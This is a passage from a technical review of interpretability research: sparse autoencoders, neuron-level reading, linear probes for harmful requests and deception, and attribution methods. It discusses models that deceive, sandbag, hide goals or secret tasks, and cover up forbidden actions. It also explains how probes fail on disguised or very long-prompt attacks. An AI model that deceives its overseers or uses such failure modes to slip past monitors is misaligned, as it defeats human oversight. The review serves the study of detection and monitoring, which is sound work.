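Some of the best evidence for SAEs comes from using them to study datasets. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as how many people clicked on a headline, and had a language model describe each one. This produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods they compared it with. That is good evidence that SAEs can suggest useful ideas about texts, but weaker evidence about networks, because a hypothesis about headlines can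 be correct whether or not the embedding model has a separate feature for it.

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to the original purpose of SAEs. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the latents whose activity changed most after such training. Without having to guess beforehand that a persona was involved, they found one that fired on text spoken by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this latent made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

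The intervention matters in that example because a convincing description isn't enough. In the frozen-weight study, Korznikov and colleagues found latents in their partly frozen SAEs with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Dictionaries also miss features, so a search that finds nothing suspicious doesn't rule out a problem in the model.

### Whether the benchmarks can register progress

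These scores might not show it if SAEs improved. Chanin repeated each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how large a difference between two SAEs' single-run scores must be to be reliable. The threshold for the usual single-latent probing test was 0.035, so the gap of 0.029 between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE and their frozen decoder would be too small to trust in a single run. A larger version of the test, with 113 classification tasks instead of five datasets, needed a difference of only 0.004.

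Two of the tests have a worse problem than noise, because their scores can fall as an SAE trains for longer. Spurious correlation removal trains a biased classifier, for instance on data where every doctor is male, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers keep working. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested them during training. Both scores fell as training continued when the tests removed 500 latents. The spurious correlation removal score also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents.

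Artificial data makes the problem clearer because trained dictionaries can be compared with a perfect one. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect SAE with the true feature directions and exact activations. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.

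Probing did better, with a rank correlation of 0.49–0.87 for features within the dictionary's reach when the classifier could use 16 latents. But accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it barely distinguished between them, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The hardest test was the one most like everyday research. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best with each seed. When the SAEs differed more, the scores ranked them reasonably consistently (an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions).

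SAEBench can detect large improvements, but it would miss many of the small ones that usually add up to a better training method. Reconstruction error is the most precise score available, but it can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for a correct one when too few latents are active. A lack of improvement on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that better training has stopped helping. Chanin thinks the tests can be fixed, mainly with more datasets and more careful classifier training, and results from the 113-task version suggest that this works.

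### Reading the neurons directly

All of these comparisons assume that interpreting a network requires a dictionary. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network's feedforward (MLP) layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake, caused by weak tools and flawed early networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

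The main example is InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence for neurons with several unrelated meanings. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata counts 99–100% of them as easily interpretable after architectural changes of the kind that later became standard, with the same model size and training data. If this result holds up, changing the network under study can remove a difficulty that researchers had attributed to superposition.

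Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Two projects from 2023 found far less. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the other counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that extend from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

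In a more formal study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero raised the language-model loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description also repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off.

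Using neurons would avoid several failures of SAEs. Neurons are the network's own parts, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network whose random seed changes the results. But the evidence that neurons are interpretable has weak points.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, since random text rarely resembles the passages that make a neuron fire. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar test, and their soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on it. The simulation result is stronger because it tests whether the description captures the neuron's function in the model.

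Counting a neuron's jobs also requires judgement. Cammarata says the count changes with how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job, and advises against treating it as precise. Weak activations tend to add more loosely related meanings. Tigges and colleagues likewise find that descriptions fit best when a neuron fires strongly, and they accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

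Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Individual neurons may therefore be readable, but explaining a single fact still takes a long list of them, and grouping them is close to what dictionaries were meant to do.

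Neurons, like SAEs, have to be compared with other methods on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models without a dictionary, although people defend SAEs for this kind of discovery.

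Nobody has published a broad comparison of neurons and SAEs on the same tasks and the same model. Neurons also can't replace every SAE, because the residual stream has no neurons and attention layers also write to it. The claim matters commercially too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

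### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a wider change of direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on test tasks such as finding a model's hidden goal. It starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and probes, and turns to more complex ones only when those fail.

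They gave three reasons. More capable models had made it possible to answer new questions. They were disappointed with progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. The second reason applies to much more than SAEs, and the team still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that year.

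A forum post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this way of measuring progress. The post argues that interpretability research has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so judging both by the same task scores will favour work that raises the score over work that improves understanding. The objection has some force for discovery, where there may be no score to compare. It's less convincing for detection and steering, because SAE researchers had themselves proposed those uses.

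A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

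Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions, and the concern that written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

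These are reasons to want usable tools soon, but they don't settle whether dictionaries are useful. As recently as June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE design by members of its fellowship programme, who called SAEs "a valuable tool". Lindsey describes it as increasingly urgent to monitor models by inspecting their activations directly, by whatever method.

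## Probes that fail on new data or find unused information

Probes are the usual tool for monitoring a model's activations. They add almost no computation to running the model, and they usually beat SAE latents at detecting concepts researchers can label. Google already uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But a probe that is 99% accurate in testing can miss nearly every case in a different kind of text, because it learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training data. Even a probe that works on every kind of text may be detecting information that the model never uses.

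### How a probe learns the wrong property

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second averages +3 for requests phrased as commands and −3 for all others. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, every harmful request is phrased as a command and no harmless request is.

A probe fitted by least squares gives the second number three times the weight of the first, because the second separates the two classes three times as widely. The probe is right on 99.9% of new requests of the same kind. But a harmful request phrased as a question scores 1 − 9 = −8 on average, and the probe catches only 0.6% of such requests. It also flags more than 99% of harmless commands. A probe that used only the first number would be right 84% of the time on every kind of request, but it would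 score lower on test data like the training set.

More data of the same kind only pins down the wrong direction more precisely. To move it, the training data needs exceptions, meaning harmful requests that aren't commands and harmless ones that are:

| Exceptions in the training data | Weight of the second number relative to the first | Harmful commands caught | Other harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
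| None | 3 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 99% | 27% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 94% | 66% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Training on the exceptions lowers the probe's accuracy somewhat on the familiar cases, so a researcher who tests only on those cases could conclude that varied data makes it worse.

### Near-perfect scores that collapse

Real safety datasets contain shortcuts like this one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones in seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two other collections of harmful prompts.

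To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Alarming words also caused the probes to flag 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

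Probing a larger model didn't reliably improve accuracy. With one training set, accuracy on a new dataset fell from 42% to 17% between the 8B and 70B Llama models, but rose from 12% to 36% between the 7B and 72B Qwen models. Reading a different layer or adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference. Yet three of the models could recognise harm when asked directly, classifying at least 96% of the prompts in each dataset correctly. The probes were trained on at most 1,000 prompts from one harmful and one ordinary source, so they could easily have relied on features other than harm.

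Accuracy near zero can also have a simpler cause, a threshold that doesn't suit the new data. A probe gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. If new harmful prompts score between −3 and −1 and new harmless ones between −9 and −6, the probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but a threshold of 0 misses all the harmful ones. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would have restored.

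Thresholds also affected the best-known result on deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. The probe still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones well, with AUROCs of at least 0.96, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

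*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used four datasets from earlier work to test whether probes fail on new data because their direction is badly chosen or because the information is missing. A probe trained on roleplayed deception in Llama 3.1 8B was tested on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that hide insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.87–0.95, even when restricted to the 100 directions along which the roleplay activations varied most. So those directions contained the information, but the first probe weighted them badly.

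They then looked for a few of those directions that would transfer. Using labels from the new datasets, they found 13–15 directions for the two hard cases. A probe trained only on roleplay but limited to these directions reached 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging. A monitor would not have such labels in practice, so they also had a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and pick the directions that seemed to describe deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training set, but it suggests that restricting which directions a probe can use can matter as much as adding data.

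### Training on more varied text

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. Adding several styles to the training data raised it to about 0.98 on styles the probe had never seen. The two-number example predicts this improvement, since varied styles break the link between style and label.

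Changes of subject or task are harder for probes. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the test data came from another domain. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reported a more encouraging result, in which a simple truthfulness probe trained on many datasets beat two baselines on seven of eight datasets from unfamiliar tasks.

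One response is to aim probes at particular kinds of deception rather than look for a universal detector. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* reports that this improved accuracy by 20% on average over ten scenarios, and that the instructions used to generate the training examples explain 70% of a deception probe's performance. The approach helps only if the user knows in advance which kind of deception to expect.

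Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built one very broad training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and "Yes" is honest in some and a lie in others. A probe therefore can't identify the lies from the reply alone or from the accuracy of the earlier answer alone.

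At test time, the researchers often append the same kind of question to the conversation, score it once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels whatever the surrounding text adds equally to both scores.

One study tested probes on software agents that had secretly received a second, harmful task. The probes' performance improved as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples, and it hadn't levelled off. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The probes had trained almost entirely on text that the studied models hadn't written, so training on other models' text doesn't rule out good transfer.

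Every training sample drew equally on all 28 sources, so the curve shows the effect of adding examples but not of adding variety. The researchers also picked a different follow-up question for each test environment, because a general one caused too many false alarms in long tasks. For the detection rates, they set each threshold on the test episodes themselves. A company monitoring a new kind of agent would have to choose the question and the threshold without knowing which episodes were harmful.

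More varied training data doesn't help every probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type on a more varied dataset, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Attacks inside very long prompts

Sometimes the probe's design causes the failure. A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a 100-token harmful request sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it makes up only one part in 9,000 of that average. If its tokens score +10 and all the others score −1, the average is about −0.999, so the probe misses the attack.

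Taking the highest token score solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has a 59% chance of causing at least one.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, dealt with both problems by averaging within a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest window. A short attack fills a whole window, while a single odd token gets diluted by its neighbours. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with these results:

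| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for each token) | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 36% |
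| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

A new architecture closed nearly the whole gap on long prompts without any long training data. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Neither helped much with disguised attacks, so length and disguise are separate problems. Architecture also made much more difference than the random seed. Replacing the linear probe that averages over tokens with the best design cut a weighted error rate from 0.064 to 0.025, while picking the best of 100 seeds typically lowered it by 0.003.

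In tests on agents, how much a more complex probe helped depended on the model. In *Telling FIBS*, four probe architectures scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, averaging linear probes from several layers gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98. There are theoretical reasons to expect some gain from more complex probes. Under superposition, a linear probe that is perfect in training can fail on new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a bound showing that, with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear decoding needs roughly 920 dimensions, while linear readout of all the features needs about 20,000.

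### Larger studied models

Probes generally get better as the studied model grows. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this on 20 models from five families. Probes on many public datasets were already near the ceiling with 32 labels, so the researchers built six harder ones out of pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Their law for probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, is

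$$E(N,D) = F(N) + \big(0.5 - F(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad F(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ the number of labels and $F(N)$ the floor that remains with unlimited labels. For a probe that judges whether statements are true in Qwen2.5 models, $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$, which gives these errors:

| Labels | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
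|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Moving from a 7B to a 72B model with 10,000 labels therefore helps more than collecting a hundred times as many labels for the 7B model. Halving the floor requires a model about 23 times larger. The law's predictions differ from the measurements by 0.03 on average, and its constants vary between tasks and model families. The test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the law doesn't describe how probes perform on unfamiliar text.

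Some studies tested transfer at several model sizes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes generalise better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2, a probe trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers was over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. *Caught in the Act* (2025) also found that deception probes became more accurate between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. However, the larger models more often obeyed instructions to deceive (79% of responses, compared with 67%), so part of that gain may come from clearer examples of deception.

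*Did you lie?* found that detectors caught prompted lies more accurately in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The rank correlations between capability and accuracy were 0.41–0.71 for the four detectors tested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a lie detector to choose which responses careful reviewers should check during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1B model to 14% for a 405B model. Larger models don't remove the risk of failure on new data, however, because a mismatch between the detector's training data and the responses could raise false alarms to impractical levels.

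Lies are harder to detect when a model has been trained to tell them than when a prompt asks for them. Cooney and colleagues trained 27B models to hide things, for instance to assume that the user is a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. On these models, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, about chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounts for part of the drop. A probe trained to read the model's answer to a question such as "did you lie?" did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The models trained this way were all about the same size, so nobody knows whether this gap shrinks with scale.

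The broad training set helped here too. On seven of the same secretive models and one new one, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* had a median AUROC of 0.91. But comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question did equally well, so the question itself probably explains some of the probe's success.

### Information the network ignores

Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer, which encodes both a shape and a colour. After that layer, one network computes its output from the shape alone and the other uses both. A colour probe trained on that layer gets the same activations and labels from either network, so it learns the same weights and reaches the same accuracy. No amount of data or probe capacity could distinguish the networks, because they differ only after that layer. Changing the colour in the activation and running the rest of the network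 would distinguish them.

This limit is structural because it follows from what a probe is. Researchers recognised it long before anyone built probes for deception. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding what the network had learned. They introduced control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays fixed wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on grammar and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its 97% is poor evidence that the network represents grammar.

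The following year, Pimentel and colleagues used information theory to argue that accuracy measures the wrong thing. If $X$ is the text, $h(X)$ the activation and $Y$ the label, then

$$I(Y;\, h(X)) \le I(Y;\, X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Processing a text can't add information about its label, and if the text can be reconstructed from the activations, none has been lost either. An ideal probe would therefore find in the activations exactly what the text contains, whatever the network had learned. A weaker probe avoids this, but the result then depends on how weak the researcher makes it. That turns the question into how easily a probe can extract the property, which is worth knowing but still doesn't establish use.

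Probes can find information even in networks with random weights, which have not learned to use it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, using the activations of an untrained BERT model. The paper recommends comparing every probe's results with those from such a network. This comparison removed some false findings and shrank many others. It can show that training made a property easier for a probe to detect, but not that the trained network uses that property.

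*Telling FIBS* includes a control that keeps the text the same and changes the model. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so the text gives no clue to which denial is the lie. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It had trained on other kinds of falsehood, so it couldn't simply have learned to tell the two models apart. The probe therefore extracts more than the text contains, but the result doesn't show whether the lying model uses that signal when it decides what to say.

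Researchers can also overestimate how much knowledge a model has but doesn't use. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) confirms that truthfulness probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores or conceals what it knows, because the probe learned from many labelled examples and the model had none. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe on two of three datasets, by 4 and 7 percentage points, and less accurate by 2 points on the third.

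### Erasing what a probe finds

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and watch what changes. Elazar and colleagues developed a method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and find its direction $v$, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
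4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

A probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected the network's predictions. Ravichander and colleagues showed that networks encode properties of language that are useless for the task the networks were trained on.

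Equally accurate probes can also find directions that differ in how much they affect the model's output. *The Geometry of Truth* compares logistic regression with the simpler difference-in-means method. In larger models the two generalised about equally well, but changing activations along the difference-in-means direction influenced the model's answers more. This is probably because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, which helps it read a property but moves it away from the direction along which the network varies that property.

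Erasure gets harder in large models. When *Caught in the Act* repeatedly removed the directions that probes used to detect deception, probe accuracy collapsed quickly in models below 3 billion parameters, but larger models had tens to hundreds of directions that a probe could still use. Removing that many directions is likely to damage unrelated information, so the comparison with random directions is essential.

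If disabling a pathway doesn't change a network's behaviour, the network may still normally use that pathway, because networks often have others that can take over. Some interventions activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which can wrongly suggest that it relies on the information being tested. Interventions are the right kind of evidence, but a single one rarely settles whether a network uses a property. The evidence is much stronger when increasing and decreasing the property change the behaviour in opposite, predictable ways.

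A monitor can rely on information the model doesn't use, such as a signal that reliably accompanies cyberattack requests. Whether the model uses the information matters more when a developer wants to use a probe as evidence that the model has no hidden goal, because that is a claim about what drives the model's behavior.

### Labels that may be wrong

A probe can only be as good as its labels, and nobody is sure which examples count as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several problems with common datasets.

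A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably deceives more like an opossum playing dead by reflex than a poker player bluffing to change what an opponent believes. A detector's success on that model may be weak evidence that it would work on one that plans its deception. It is also doubtful whether roleplay counts as deception. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction, but the benchmark would count the answer as dishonest.

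Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If a dataset labels that claim a lie, a probe trained on it may learn to detect sincere mistakes.

*Telling FIBS* avoids some of these difficulties by detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This approach works best when the transcript contains the fact that the statement contradicts. A check by another language model put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%. For facts outside the transcript, researchers still need independent evidence of what the model believes.

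Models trained to have secrets were supposed to supply that evidence, but some may never have learned their secrets. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model, trained to believe its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. Their own versions assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on another. The test questions could be answered without assuming a gender, so these figures understate how far the belief generalized.

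Wrong labels also limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. If a share $q$ of the statements labeled as lies are honest, the detector will rank them no higher than other honest statements, and its AUROC will be $1 - q/2$ instead of 1. More test data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

One of the secretive models was trained to do badly at maths on purpose and to deny it. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* detected its denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. A perfect detector would get the same score if about three quarters of the denials weren't lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour that explanation because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the bad maths, which may have made the model aware of its behaviour. They could be right, but the same argument could be used to explain away almost any missed lie. Without another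 way to establish what the model believed, we can't tell whether the probe missed lies or the test labelled sincere denials as lies.

As Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can catch some other way. One way is to check the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did when they selected their examples, but this favours beliefs that the model writes down.

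## Input attributions that mislead about model behaviour

Input attribution starts from a particular output and scores how much each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a column in a table, contributed to it. People use these scores to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a bank would have approved an applicant with a higher income, or whether an X-ray classifier reacts to the hospital's watermark. Some errors in these answers come from noisy gradients, and researchers have found ways to reduce them. Other errors remain even when the scores are computed exactly.

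### Three ways to score the same inputs

Gradient saliency scores each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others are held fixed.

Integrated Gradients (IG) compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often all zeros or a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input travelled:

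$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline to their actual values, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The baseline is usually a sample of training data, in which case SHAP also averages over the sample.

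Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ at the point $(3, 2)$, where the output is 12, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$.

- **Gradient.** The derivatives are $x_2^2 = 4$ and $2x_1x_2 = 12$.
- **IG.** A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the derivatives are $4\alpha^2$ and $12\alpha^2$, which average 4/3 and 4. Multiplying by the distances, 3 and 2, gives 4 and 8.
- **SHAP.** If $x_1$ switches first, the output stays at 0 and $x_2$ then adds 12. If $x_2$ switches first, $x_1$ adds the 12. Each input gets 6 on average.

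| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| IG or SHAP, baseline (3, 0) | 0 | 12 | 12 |

All of these scores are correct by their own definitions. IG and SHAP both satisfy completeness, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Both methods are also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

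The last row shows how much the baseline matters. With a baseline of $(3, 0)$, $x_1$ scores zero because it is 3 in both the baseline and the input, yet raising it from 3 to 4 would raise the output from 12 to 16.

### Reducing gradient noise

A neural network's output can fluctuate with very small changes in its input. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, but its gradient varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at a point is therefore useful only for predicting the effect of extremely small changes in $x$.

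SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input. In this example, with perturbations of about 0.01, an average over 100 copies is typically within 0.7 of the true trend, and an average over 10,000 copies within 0.07. More compute therefore reduces the sampling error. But the average describes a smoothed version of the function, so perturbations that are too large will also remove behaviour the researcher wanted to see.

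Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes how credit flows backwards through the network. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to attention layers, found that multiplying each input by its gradient was fast but suffered from noise and low faithfulness. LRP replaces the gradient with special rules at the operations that cause trouble, and it still needs only one backward pass. Three such rules deal with common parts of a language model:

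- A normalisation layer divides an activation by its overall size. Doubling the activation leaves the result unchanged, so activation times gradient adds up to zero and the credit disappears. The LRP rule treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the credit add up to the layer's output.
- Some layers multiply two numbers. For 3 × 4, number times gradient gives each one 12, a total of 24 for an output of 12. The rule halves each share to 6.
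- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. The rule treats the factor as a constant, which keeps its curvature out of the backward pass.

These rules come from *R-lens*, which applies them to a related readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, Anthropic's J-lens averages derivatives over many texts and positions to find the internal activity pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. In early layers, its readouts are often meaningless strings.

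The LRP rules showed that early layers do contain information the lens can read, so a lack of such information does not explain the original lens's results there. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original first did so at layer 14. Removing the directions found by the modified lens also generally hurt the models' answers more than removing those found by the original, though this test used only 30 questions. The new rules brought no improvement on the smallest models, and their advantage grew with model size. Errors that build up as gradients pass through more layers could explain this pattern, but the tested models also differed in architecture.

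In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey at Anthropic described a further improvement, the J++ lens, in a short note. They had found that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate set of derivatives to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also uses the LRP rules and filters out spurious words. They report that it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they give no figures and describe the work as preliminary.

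Changing the studied network can help too. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers follow the visible edges of objects, while those of ordinary classifiers look like noise. The reason is probably that adversarial training punishes steep gradients. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the loss can rise by about

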